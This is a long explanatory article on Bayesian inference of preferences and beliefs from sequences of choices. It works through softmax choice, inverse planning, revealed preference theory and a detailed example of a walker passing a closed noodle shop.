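# Inferring preferences from sequences of choices

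## Preferences, beliefs and plans: the ideas needed

Preference inference means using an agent's actions to work out what it wants. Economists do it to predict demand, psychologists study how ordinary people infer one another's preferences, and machine-learning researchers build programs that infer preferences to recommend a film or copy a skill. The task is difficult in all three fields because a choice depends on more than preference. Evans's 2015 thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, treats choices as depending on a person's beliefs and plans as well as preferences, so a mistaken belief or an inefficient plan makes the preferences harder to infer.

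*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who leaves work and walks through town to eat at a vegetarian cafe. The town also has a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. She takes a route past the noodle shop instead of a shorter one that passes the door of a donut branch.

An observer can infer from the meal that the walker probably likes the cafe better than noodles or donuts. That guess assumes that she knew what else was open and that she ended up where she had meant to go.

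The longer walk puts both in doubt. Perhaps she wanted noodles, found the shop shut, and settled for the cafe. Or perhaps she wanted the cafe but knew she would give in at the donut shop's door, so she avoided it. She may also enjoy walking, or have taken a wrong turn. An observer who knows the route still cannot be sure which explanation is right, but now has a reason to consider them and some evidence to compare them.

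### Utilities and beliefs

An agent has a *preference* when it wants one thing more than another. A *utility function* represents preferences by giving a number to each outcome or step. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, assigns utilities to the places in the same town. The cafe has a utility of 3, the noodle shop 2 and each donut branch 1, and each step of walking subtracts 0.1.

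Even when preferences are given numerical values, "what the walker wants" can mean several things. Evans separates basic preferences from derived ones. The walker's preference for salad is derived if she wants it only because she wants to be healthy. He also separates actual preferences from informed ones, which are roughly the preferences she would have if she knew the relevant facts.

A *belief* is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to the ways the world might be. If the walker is 95% sure that the noodle shop is open when it is shut, her belief is false, but walking towards the shop may still be sensible given that belief.

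The simplest setting for these ideas is a *one-shot choice*, a single selection from a set of options. The textbook gives the example of Tom, a diner who cares only about the quality of his meal. A bad meal has a utility of −10 for him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The chances of a bad, good and spectacular meal are 20%, 60% and 20% at the Italian restaurant, and 5%, 90% and 5% at the French one. Tom multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results to get the *expected utility*, which is 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one, so he chooses the French one. An observer who didn't know these probabilities might conclude that Tom likes French cooking, although he has no preference for either cuisine.

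### From a single choice to a walk

Unlike Tom, the walker makes many small choices, and each one changes what she can do next. The usual formal description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*, which has four parts: the *states* (here, her positions on the street map), the *actions* open to her in each state (up, down, left, right), the chances of moving from one state to another after each action, and the utility of each action in each state. In this town the moves are certain, but on a muddy hillside a hiker who meant to go right could slip downhill.

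Adding up the utilities along each route on the textbook's map gives the following totals.

| Destination and route | Steps | Utility of the meal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut branch near the start | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Donut branch on the short way to the cafe | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noodle shop | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cafe, short way | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Cafe, long way | 9 | 3 | 2.1 |

A walker with these utilities, full knowledge and no weakness for donuts should take the short way. The detour lowers her utility by only 0.2, but it brings no benefit to make up for that.

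To choose well at the first corner she has to think about the later ones. Formally, the expected utility of an action is its immediate utility plus the expected utility of whatever she will do afterwards:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + average of EU(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action she will take there. The definition is recursive, and the calculation ends when she reaches a restaurant or runs out of time. Almost all the value of going up the street comes from the cafe at the end, provided that she will actually carry on to it.

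A *trajectory* is the ordered record of the states she was in and the action she took in each. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what she does, or the probability of each action, in every state, including states she never enters. The observer sees the trajectory and has to guess the policy. One explanation for the detour is that she is avoiding temptation, in which case she stays off the short street because of what she *would* do at the donut door, a state she never enters.

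The choices in a trajectory depend on each other in a way that choices from different occasions usually don't. Suppose the observer has a diary instead of a route: donuts on Monday, the cafe on Tuesday, noodles on Thursday. Monday's donuts were not a step towards Tuesday's salad, so the observer can ignore the order of the days unless the walker wanted variety. The order of turns in a walk matters, since each turn makes sense only because of the turns that follow. A University of Queensland textbook chapter on Markov decision processes similarly contrasts one-time tasks, whose inputs are independent of each other, with series of decisions over time. Real data often have both kinds of structure, as in a month of commutes where each journey is a trajectory.

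### Why observers assume noisy choice

The calculations so far describe an agent who always picks the best option. Observers rarely assume this. Most of them use the *softmax* rule, on which better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all available actions turns the results into probabilities. For two restaurants with utilities 2 and 1, and with α = 1, e² is 7.39 and e¹ is 2.72. Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 0.73 for the better restaurant and 0.27 for the worse. With α = 0 the two are equally likely, and with α = 5 the better restaurant's probability is above 0.99. Only the difference between the utilities matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities as 2 and 1.

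The most obvious reason to allow for noise is that people make mistakes. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe call for a "soft" principle of rationality because agents can often only approximate the best sequence of actions and occasionally do something unexpected.

There is also a technical reason not to assume perfect choice. A single suboptimal step would have probability zero, so one stray turn would eliminate an explanation that fits everything else. The probability of a wrong turn depends heavily on α. In the cafe example, the two routes differ by 0.2 in utility, so at α = 10 a walker with the utilities in the table takes the longer route about 12% of the time. At α = 100, the value the textbook uses for this walker, she takes it about twice in a billion walks. An observer who assumes α = 100 has therefore almost ruled out a wrong turn before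 looking at any other evidence.

Softmax also makes mistakes rarer the more utility they lose, which seems roughly right for people. In the textbook's hiking example, a softmax agent may dawdle on the way to a peak but hardly ever walks off the steep hill beside the path. The rule is also mathematically convenient, because the choice probabilities change smoothly with the utilities.

The weakness of the softmax model is that its errors are random. A smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day is failing systematically. Evans and colleagues warn that an observer who treats a systematic failure as noise may conclude that the person never wanted the option he kept failing to choose. One such pattern is hyperbolic discounting, a way of weighting rewards by their delay that can lead people to abandon their own plans.

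### Bayes' rule for a trajectory

Everything up to this point runs forwards, from wants and beliefs to behaviour. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) call this the forward problem and use it to define the inverse problem, which starts from the behaviour and works back to a description of the agent. Bayes' rule does the inverting. Write θ for a complete guess about the walker: her utilities, her beliefs at the start, and her α. Then

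P(θ | trajectory) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₀ | s₀, b₀, θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, b₁, θ) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, bₙ, θ)

The left side is the *posterior*, the observer's probability for the guess after seeing the walk. P(θ) is the *prior*, the probability before seeing the walk. Each remaining factor is the softmax probability of one step, given where the walker was and what she believed at that moment. Her beliefs carry an index because they change during the walk. For example, she updates them if she passes the noodle shop and sees the shutters down. The observer is therefore learning about a walker who is also learning about the town.

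Suppose the observer considers two candidates, both with α = 10. The informed walker has the utilities in the table and knows that the noodle shop is shut. The hopeful walker gives noodles a utility of 4 and is sure that the shop is open. Both set off up the same street. At the fork, the informed walker would lose 0.2 in utility by turning towards the noodle shop, so she turns that way with probability 0.12. The hopeful walker expects to gain 1.2 from the same turn, so she makes it almost every time. Once the hopeful walker sees that the shop is shut, she also heads for the cafe, so the remaining steps are about equally probable for both candidates.

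The product of the step probabilities for the informed walker is therefore about 0.12 times the product for the hopeful walker. An observer who began with even odds now gives the hopeful walker a probability of 0.89. An observer who began by thinking the informed walker four times as likely now gives the hopeful walker 0.68. Almost all of this change comes from one turn. Both candidates nearly always finish at the cafe, so an observer who knew only where she ate would have stayed at the prior.

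Evaluating the formula takes a lot of computation because the observer has to solve the walker's planning problem again for every candidate θ. A naive program also plans from the same street corner repeatedly, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the walk. Storing each result for reuse makes the running time polynomial in the number of states and the time available. Evans and colleagues combined this method with a grid of possible values for the utilities, beliefs and noise, and computed the posterior at every point on the grid.

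Several walks by the same person add more factors, as long as her utilities stay fixed between walks. Baker and colleagues tested whether people accumulate evidence this way. Sixteen adults learned that an animated mouse usually ran more or less straight to a piece of cheese. In one condition, they then watched it make four runs from different places, each time going first to the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box. After the first run they expected a direct path next time, but with each further run they grew more confident that the mouse would go by way of the spot. We would expect this pattern if people start with a prior in favour of simple goals and let the evidence overturn it, although the test was small, with only sixteen people and one maze.

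### Where the problem arose

Economists were the first to study how to infer preferences from choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on purchases alone. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first, but her purchase doesn't show what she believed about either. Economists later built dynamic discrete choice models for people whose decision today changes their options tomorrow. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides from the Indian Institute of Science, describes the usual way to fit these models, which is to find the parameters that maximize the sum of the log probabilities of all the observed actions. That sum is the logarithm of the product in Bayes' rule above, without the prior. This method gives a single best estimate of the parameters, whereas Bayes' rule would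 give a probability distribution over many possible values.

In machine learning the problem is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, after a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) ask whether one can recover the reward function (the field's term for utilities) from the best policy and the probabilities of moving between states. Recovering it is appealing because a reward function may be the shortest description of a task and the one that carries over best to new surroundings. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir gave the method a Bayesian form in 2007. According to slides from the University of Utah, they assumed a softmax demonstrator and drew samples from the posterior over rewards. Cognitive scientists reached similar mathematics by studying how people understand each other. Baker and colleagues named their approach *inverse planning*,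 by analogy with the idea that vision is computer graphics run backwards. They thought the utility functions of inverse reinforcement learning were too unstructured to describe what people attribute to one another, which is more often a goal involving some object or person, sometimes with a preferred way of getting there.

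## What a single choice leaves open

Tom the diner chose the French restaurant. Suppose that on another evening he wants pizza and chooses the Italian one. If the kitchen has no pizza, the evening is worth 0 to him. He might think there is a 90% chance that pizza is on the menu and value it at 5, or think there is a 50% chance and value it at 9. Either way, his expected utility is 4.5 (0.9 × 5 or 0.5 × 9).

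An observer who sees only the choice can't tell the confident Tom from the keen one. If the French restaurant is worth 4 to him, the softmax rule with α = 1 gives the Italian restaurant a probability of 0.62 in both cases. By Bayes' rule, seeing the choice therefore doesn't change the odds between them. The same holds for any other belief and utility that multiply to 4.5, such as 0.75 and 6.

The choice is still evidence against some explanations. If Tom gave pizza a 50% chance and a utility of only 4, the Italian restaurant would have an expected utility of 2, and he would choose it 12% of the time. Seeing him go there lowers the odds of this explanation relative to the other two by a factor of about five. So the observer can learn something from one choice about how the expected utilities compare, but not how much of each comes from belief and how much from desire.

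The difference matters once circumstances change. Suppose the Italian restaurant puts up a sign promising pizza, and a third restaurant offers a meal that Tom values at 7. The confident Tom now expects 5 from the Italian restaurant and switches to the third restaurant, while the keen Tom expects 9 and stays.

### Revealed preference and the argument from belief

Samuelson's proposal to base demand theory on purchases grew into *revealed preference theory*, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion. People act on both their preferences and their beliefs, so a choice reveals a preference only to someone who already knows what the chooser believed. He later gave the example of Romeo, who thinks Juliet is dead and so chooses death when he could have eloped with her. An observer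 who equates preference with choice has to conclude that Romeo would rather die than live with Juliet.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses a case in which Sam eats a full spoonful of wasabi because she has mistaken it for avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will probably predict her next meal wrongly.

Games raise a further difficulty for the view that preferences are nothing more than choices. Suppose Ann moves first and Bob's reply settles the outcome. Ann's best move depends on how much she likes each outcome Bob could choose. She never chooses among those outcomes herself, so on that view she has no preference among them and no basis for her move.

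The best case for the choice-based view starts from a mathematical result. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened Samuelson's conditions on consistent purchases and showed that a shopper who meets them buys exactly what someone maximizing a utility function would buy. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. An economist predicting demand can therefore treat the utility function as a summary of choices and say nothing about the shopper's mind. Choices are also most of the evidence economists have, and inferring a hidden mental preference from them takes an extra step. The philosopher Johanna Thoma adds that a theory that ignores mental processes can cover agents who reach their decisions in quite different ways.

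Models of consumer choice usually avoid the argument from belief by assuming that shoppers know everything relevant about the goods. That seems reasonable for someone buying her usual bread, but it doesn't help with Sam. A defender could say that Sam chose what she took to be avocado, but to describe her choice that way, the observer would first have to know what she believed.

Beck replies that economists can have the advantages Thoma lists without reducing preferences to choices. They can define a preference by what it causes, whatever it is made of, and still use it to explain the choice. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, also defend treating preferences and beliefs as real, as physicists do electrons. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks that Hausman didn't go far enough, and that choices wouldn't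 reveal preferences even if the beliefs were given. An observer who wants to predict Tom's next dinner needs to know what Tom expects to find on the menu, whoever is right about what a preference is.

### What makes one choice informative

When a chooser plainly knows what is on offer, we don't have to guess at her beliefs, and one choice can be good evidence of a preference. The strength of that evidence depends on what she turned down. Jern's textbook chapter *Social cognition* compares two people who both end up with a peach. Rue takes a peach, an apple and an orange when the alternative is a banana. Jules takes a peach when the alternative is an apple, an orange and a banana.

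If every fruit has a utility of 1, the softmax rule gives Rue's choice a probability of 0.88 and Jules's choice 0.12. If the peach instead has a utility of 4, the probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.73. An observer who initially thought these two sets of utilities equally likely would give the higher value for peaches a probability of 0.53 after Rue's choice and 0.86 after Jules's. Rue's choice is weak evidence about peaches because almost anyone would have made it.

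Jern and Kemp, in *Decision factors that support preference learning*, explain that a choice is stronger evidence of liking an item when the chosen option contains little else and when the chooser gave up more to get it. The grouping of the rejected items also matters, because it takes a stronger liking to pick one candy over a bag of three than over three bags of one. A choice is especially informative about an item that only the chosen option contains. It gives no evidence about an item that every option contains, because the chooser would have got that item anyway.

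Social psychologists had stated some of these principles in the 1960s and 1970s but had no way to weigh one against another. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) derived the weights from a model of choice. The model adds up the utilities of the items in each option, applies the softmax rule, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the utilities. In a simplified example, each candy is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, so its average value before any choice is 1.40. The results for candy x are as follows.

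| Choice | Average utility of x afterwards | Probability of the choice if no candy beats x | Surprise (1 ÷ overall probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and x, rejecting b and x | 1.40 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| a and x, rejecting b | 1.45 | 0.82 | 1.30 |
| x, rejecting a | 1.51 | 0.59 | 2.00 |
| x, rejecting a and b separately | 1.56 | 0.42 | 3.00 |

The last two columns describe rival theories of how people judge these choices. If an observer considers only how well the choice fits someone who loves x, she would treat rejecting one candy as better evidence than rejecting two, which is backwards. If she considers only how surprising the choice is, she would find the first row as informative as the third, even though x was in both bags in the first row.

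### The 47 choices

To test the model, Jern and colleagues gave 43 students a stack of cards, each showing one person's choice among bags of candy. The students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for candy x. The 47 choices covered every arrangement of up to five kinds of candy, under a few restrictions that kept the set manageable. On average, the students ranked choosing x alone over a bag of the other four candies highest, and choices with only one bag on offer lowest.

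The model's order matched the students' average order almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean identical orders. The clearest mismatch was that the students ranked choices with only one bag below choices where every bag contains x, while the model ranks these two kinds of uninformative choice equally. The surprise theory had a correlation of 0.74. The theory based only on fit had a correlation of −0.51, so it tended to reverse the students' order.

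The researchers also tried a model with no theory of choice, which added up ten weighted surface features, such as the number of rejected bags. They fitted the weights to part of the students' rankings. On choices left out of the fitting, the model's average correlation was 0.77, and a version that penalized large weights reached 0.85. The inverse model averaged 0.98 on the same choices without fitting.

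The evidence was weaker for unpleasant options. Another 42 students ranked the same choices, with electric shocks in place of candy, by how well they thought the chooser tolerated shock x. The inverse model's correlation with their rankings fell to 0.90, close to the penalized feature model's 0.88. For 21 of the 39 students kept in the analysis, a single feature predicted the ranking better than the inverse model did.

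In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier report of the experiment, Jern, Lucas and Kemp grouped these 39 students by the similarity of their rankings. Eight seemed to judge how tolerable shock x was in itself, and twelve seemed to judge whether it was the most tolerable of the shocks. Surface features better explained the rankings of nine more, and the remaining ten fitted no group. People may well reason backwards from a model of choice when the options are pleasant, but they seem to use several methods when the options are shocks.

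The model also handles a conflict that the psychologist Newtson couldn't explain in 1974. Lee picks candy x with one other candy, rejecting two bags of two. Rachel picks x alone, rejecting two bags of one. Lee gave up more candies, which suggests that he has the stronger preference for x, but Rachel got nothing besides x, which suggests that she does. With the utilities in the table, the probability that x is worth 2 is 0.556 for Rachel and 0.545 for Lee. Rachel's is slightly higher because, even if Lee loves x, a poor second candy could have made another bag more attractive to him. Twenty people who saw this pair of choices also leaned towards Rachel, as Newtson's participants had done.

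In a further experiment, thirty people judged that choosing the same thing repeatedly was stronger evidence of liking it than choosing it once. If choosers never made errors and nothing hidden affected them, the repetition would add no information. People therefore seem to expect choices to be noisy, as the softmax rule describes.

Counting the rejected options can lead to wrong inferences, though. Suppose one commuter drives when she could take a red bus, and another drives when she could take a red bus or an identical blue one. The softmax model assigns the second commuter a stronger preference for driving, even though the blue bus didn't give her a meaningfully different option.

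Young children also pay attention to the alternatives. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, applied a similar model to an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of one kind from a box. The children then had two rounds to pick the toy that Squirrel liked. On average, they picked the same kind as Squirrel in 0.96 of the two rounds when the box held only that kind, 1.29 when it made up half the toys, and 1.67 when it made up 18%. A puppet with no preference would take five in a row about once in 32 tries from the half-and-half box, but only about once in 5,300 from the last one. Lucas and colleagues also used the model to explain an earlier finding. After an adult showed that she liked broccoli and disliked crackers, most 14-month-olds offered her the crackers that they liked themselves, while most 18-month-olds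 offered broccoli. On this account, a child who has seen few choices has little reason to think that tastes differ. This explanation is less secure than the one for the squirrel experiment because it rests on simulated food choices.

### Separating belief from utility with bets

The people in these experiments had no reason to doubt that the chooser knew what was in each bag or box, but Tom's observer doesn't know what Tom expected of the kitchen. An experimenter could find out by offering Tom more choices, each of which could be a one-shot choice.

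The experimenter might start by measuring Tom's belief. She offers him a choice between two bets that each pay £20. One pays if the Italian restaurant has pizza tonight, and the other pays if a ball drawn from a jar of 70 red and 30 white balls is red. The prize is the same in both bets, so its utility cancels out and Tom should bet on whichever event he thinks is more probable. The confident Tom bets on pizza and the keen Tom bets on the jar. The experimenter can find Tom's probability for pizza by changing the number of red balls until he has no preference between the bets.

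The experimenter next measures his utility for pizza. She offers him a choice between the French meal for certain and a draw from the jar, which wins him a pizza if the ball is red and nothing otherwise. If pizza is worth 5 to him, he is indifferent when the jar has 80 red balls, because 0.8 × 5 equals the 4 he gets from the French meal. If pizza is worth 9, he is indifferent at about 44 red balls. The menu no longer matters, because she knows his chance of winning the pizza.

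In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Frank Ramsey showed how to do this without a jar of known odds. He first looked for a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake and thinks as likely to be true as false. Suppose she prefers outcome A to B. If she is indifferent between getting A when the proposition is true and B when it is false, and the reverse, she must give it a probability of ½. The experimenter can then use the proposition as a fair coin to compare utilities. If the agent is indifferent between a toss for A or D and a toss for B or C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the gap in utility between A and B equals the gap between C and D.

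Once the outcomes have utilities, the experimenter can measure the agent's belief in any other proposition p. She looks for an outcome C that the agent would exchange evenly for a bet that pays A if p is true and B if it is false. Then

P(p) = (u(C) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B))

Leonard Savage gave a full set of conditions in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His agent ranks every *act*, meaning every way of assigning an outcome to each state the world might be in. The ranking must be complete and free of cycles. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome must not change which act she prefers. Her ranking of the outcomes must be the same in every state, and which event she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Savage proved that if these and some technical conditions hold, a single probability distribution and a utility function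 reproduce all her choices. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale remain arbitrary.

These conditions are demanding. Tom would have to rank acts that could never happen, such as eating the restaurant's pizza on a night when it has none. People also break the conditions. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, so no probabilities fit both.

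Even an agent who meets all of Savage's conditions can mislead the experimenter if she has *state-dependent utility*, meaning that a prize's worth depends on which state is true. Suppose £20 is worth twice as much to Tom when there is pizza to spend it on. If he thinks there is a 50% chance of pizza, he'll be indifferent between the two bets when the jar has about 67 red balls. An experimenter who assumes that the money is always worth the same will record his belief as 0.67. Tom prefers £20 to nothing whether or not there is pizza, so the experimenter can't detect the mistake from his ranking of the prizes.

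As with Tom's dinner, the ambiguity arises because expected utility multiplies probability by utility. The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(s, f(s)). If an observer doubles the probability of one state, halves all the utilities in it, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the comparison between any two acts stays the same. So more bets of the same kind can't distinguish the original probabilities and utilities from the new ones. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that utility doesn't depend on the state.

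Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. He imagined a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation and who would have little use for money if she died. The man might rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thought her chance of surviving was no better than 50%. An experimenter can reduce the problem by choosing a prize whose value depends little on the event, but she has to use something other than the bets to judge how much it depends on it.

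If that assumption and Savage's conditions hold, a well-designed set of one-shot choices can reveal both what Tom believes and what he wants. His dinner choice was ambiguous because the observer saw only one choice, and nobody had designed the options to separate his beliefs from his desires. Observers outside the laboratory can rarely design the options, but they can sometimes see the route a person took to reach them.

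## Why the steps say more than the outcome

An observer can learn more from a route than from the meal at the end of it if four premises hold.

1. Each step depends on what the walker wants, what she believes and how she plans.
2. Explanations that agree on the outcome can differ on how probable some step was.
3. The observer sees that step and knows what the walker could have done instead.
4. The observer's model of planning is roughly right.

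Bayes' rule then favours the explanations under which the step was more probable, even if the outcome favours none of them. The fourth premise can fail, and an observer with a wrong model may grow more confident in a wrong answer with every step she sees. We assume for now that the premise holds.

A route includes its outcome, so for any explanation θ

P(route | θ) = P(outcome | θ) × P(route | outcome, θ)

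Under any explanation of a walker's choices, the probability of her route is the probability that she would end up where she did, multiplied by the probability that she would take this route given that she ended up there. An observer who sees only the outcome can use only the first factor. Seeing the route adds information only if the second factor differs between explanations.

### The closed noodle shop

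In this version of the town, the walker can reach the cafe by a direct road of four blocks or a longer one of six. After three blocks, the longer road passes a noodle shop that has permanently closed. Each block normally lowers her utility by 1, α is 1, and she can't leave a road or turn back once she has picked it. Today she takes the longer road and eats at the cafe.

She may be a cafe-goer, who values the cafe at 10 and knows that the noodle shop has closed. She may be a noodle-seeker, who values noodles at 10 and the cafe at 6, and thinks the shop is open. Or she may be a stroller, who values the cafe at 10, knows about the closure and likes walking, so that each block adds 0.5 instead of costing 1. (A stroller free to roam would never stop, which is one reason to give her only two roads.)

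| Walker | Direct road | Long road | Probability of the long road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafe-goer | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e⁶) = 0.119 |
| Noodle-seeker | 6 − 4 = 2 | 10 − 3 = 7 | e⁷ ÷ (e⁷ + e²) = 0.993 |
| Stroller | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 | e¹³ ÷ (e¹³ + e¹²) = 0.731 |

The noodle-seeker expects 7, but she will find the door shut, walk another three blocks and end up with 6 − 6 = 0.

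All three walkers eat at the cafe whichever road they take, so the meal has a probability of 1 under each explanation. An observer who began with equal priors still gives each explanation a probability of one third after seeing the meal. If she also sees which road the walker took, she divides each probability in the last column by their sum, 1.843, and gets 0.06 for the cafe-goer, 0.54 for the noodle-seeker and 0.40 for the stroller.

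The observer is still far from certain, but she can guess better than before. Suppose the three kinds of walker are equally common and she always names the most probable explanation. She would be right a third of the time if she saw only the meal. If she saw which road the walker took, she would name the noodle-seeker after the long road and the cafe-goer after the direct one, and she would be right about 62% of the time.

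The next day, the walker knows about the closure, whatever she believed before, and takes the direct road. The noodle-seeker now compares 6 − 4 = 2 with 6 − 6 = 0, so she goes directly with probability e² ÷ (e² + e⁰) = 0.881. The cafe-goer compares 6 with 4 and has the same probability. The stroller goes directly with probability 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. The observer multiplies these by yesterday's posterior:

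- Cafe-goer: 0.065 × 0.881 = 0.057
- Noodle-seeker: 0.539 × 0.881 = 0.475
- Stroller: 0.397 × 0.269 = 0.107

Dividing each by their sum, 0.638 before rounding, gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.74 and 0.17. If she had taken the long road again, the stroller's probability would have risen to 0.80 and the noodle-seeker's would have dropped to 0.18.

The second day provides evidence only against the stroller. The noodle-seeker remains about eight times as probable as the cafe-goer, because once both know that the shop has closed, either road leads them to the same meal, so the meal's value doesn't affect which road they choose. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a similar example with a robot. If a person picks one of two paths that both reach the goal, the robot learns nothing about the goal. If she instead demonstrates a path of her own, the robot can infer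 that she values reaching the goal, since she could have demonstrated a path that went elsewhere.

### What a step depends on

We can check the first premise in this example by changing one thing at a time. The cafe-goer takes the long road 12% of the time, and giving her the stroller's taste for walking raises that to 73%. Learning of the closure changes the noodle-seeker's beliefs but not her tastes, and she goes from taking the long road 99% of the time on the first day to 12% on the second. Planning also matters, because a cafe-goer who looked only one block ahead would see no difference between the roads and would take each half the time.

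The premise would fail for someone who walked purely out of habit. If the walker started taking the long road years ago and no longer thinks about it, her route is poor evidence of what she wants or believes now.

When steps do depend on all three, the observer must infer several unknowns from one movement. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman who stops in the street, turns round and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as posting a letter, or she may just be moving erratically. They call the inference ill-posed, and think people manage it because they already know a lot about what others tend to want and how they pursue it.

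Even infants seem to have some of this knowledge. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by Gergely, Csibra and others with babies of six to twelve months. Given any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, the babies could work out the third. This schema leaves out beliefs, as do the formal models in the 2009 paper, which assume that the agent can see everything relevant. That assumption works for an animated maze in full view, but it would cause errors at the noodle shop. An observer who assumed that every walker knows about the closure would have to rule out the noodle-seeker, and after the long road she would give the stroller a probability of 0.86. To keep the noodle-seeker as a possibility, she has to infer beliefs together with preferences.

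Adults consider false beliefs when the scene allows them. Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain a detour past a closed noodle shop, without telling them anything about the walker's tastes or knowledge. One wrote that the man had been heading for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. Explanations based on a false belief or a preference were more common than ones about avoiding the donut shop. In another experiment, people knew that the walker had accurate knowledge and had already seen him choose the cafe twice. They rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation. The two experiments differed in several ways, so we can't attribute the change to knowledge alone, but we would expect it if people drop the false-belief explanation once they know it can't be true.

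### Steps that add nothing

Competing explanations make the same prediction on many steps. The plainest case is a forced move. *Modeling Route Choice with Real-Time Information* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2020) describes a small road network in which every driver has to start on the same road. The softmax rule gives that road a probability of 1, because the sum over all available actions has only one term. Most of the walk past the noodle shop is also forced. The long road has six blocks, but the walker makes only one decision, at the first corner, and an observer would learn no more from a thousand forced steps than from that turn.

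Even a real choice doesn't help an observer tell people apart if they would all make it the same way. Suppose both roads began with the same two blocks of the high street, past an open donut shop. If all three walkers care equally little for donuts, they are equally likely to walk past, so the observer learns nothing about which of them she is watching. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) describes a computer method for guessing goals that takes account of this. A landmark is a fact that must become true on the way to a goal, such as having a key before opening a door. The method gives more weight to a landmark that belongs to one candidate goal than to one that several share.

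Whether a step is informative depends on which explanations the observer is considering. Walking past the donut shop doesn't distinguish the cafe-goer from the stroller, but it's good evidence that the person didn't come out for a donut. If the observer adds wanting a donut to her list of explanations, she should go back and use the steps she had ignored.

### Unknown alternatives

The third premise is probably the hardest to satisfy outside an experiment. If workmen had blocked the direct road that morning, all three walkers would have had to take the long road, so the observer should have left the probabilities at one third each. If she doesn't know about the roadworks, she will still calculate 0.06, 0.54 and 0.40, because she wrongly assumes the walker could have taken the direct road.

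An observer who suspects roadworks can allow for them. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the direct road was blocked, she averages the two cases. The probability of taking the long road is then 0.56 for the cafe-goer, just under 1 for the noodle-seeker and 0.87 for the stroller, and her posterior probabilities for the three are 0.23, 0.41 and 0.36. The choice of the long road is much weaker evidence than it would be if she were sure the direct road was open.

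Transport researchers have this problem with every journey they record. They commonly list plausible routes and assume that the traveller picked one of them. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, note that nobody can list every feasible route through a real city, and that the data don't show which routes the traveller considered. To generate a list, researchers usually guess at travellers' preferences and search for routes that suit them, although those preferences are what they are trying to estimate. This can bias their estimates unless they correct for how they sampled the routes. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) still describes two persistent weaknesses of this approach, the need to generate a list and sensitivity to which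 routes are on it.

The usual solution is to model each turn separately, so that every route in the network counts as an option. This removes the need to list the routes, but it assumes that the traveller would have considered all of them. A newcomer who has never heard of the direct road has no choice as far as she knows, even though the observer's map shows an alternative.

Jeon and colleagues describe the general trade-off. When a robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which she prefers, her options are known. When she demonstrates a task instead, her options are all the trajectories she could have shown. The robot can learn more from the demonstration, because she has in effect compared far more options than anyone could ask her about. But it has to infer what those options were, and a mistake there can lead it to the wrong preferences.

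The observer doesn't always have to see the whole route. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) study how people infer a goal from a single still image. In one image, a figure in a maze stands next to a green key, and people infer that it wants the key to reach a blue gem behind a door. Their model considers paths the figure could have taken through that spot to each goal, and weights each path by its softmax probability. It also divides the weight by the path's length, because a snapshot is less likely to catch the figure at that spot on a longer path.

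A photograph of our walker outside the noodle shop would be as informative as a film of the whole trip. Only the long road passes the shop, and it is six blocks long for everyone, so the posterior is again 0.06, 0.54 and 0.40. The observer still reasons from the steps, but she has to infer most of them.

### One choice among whole plans

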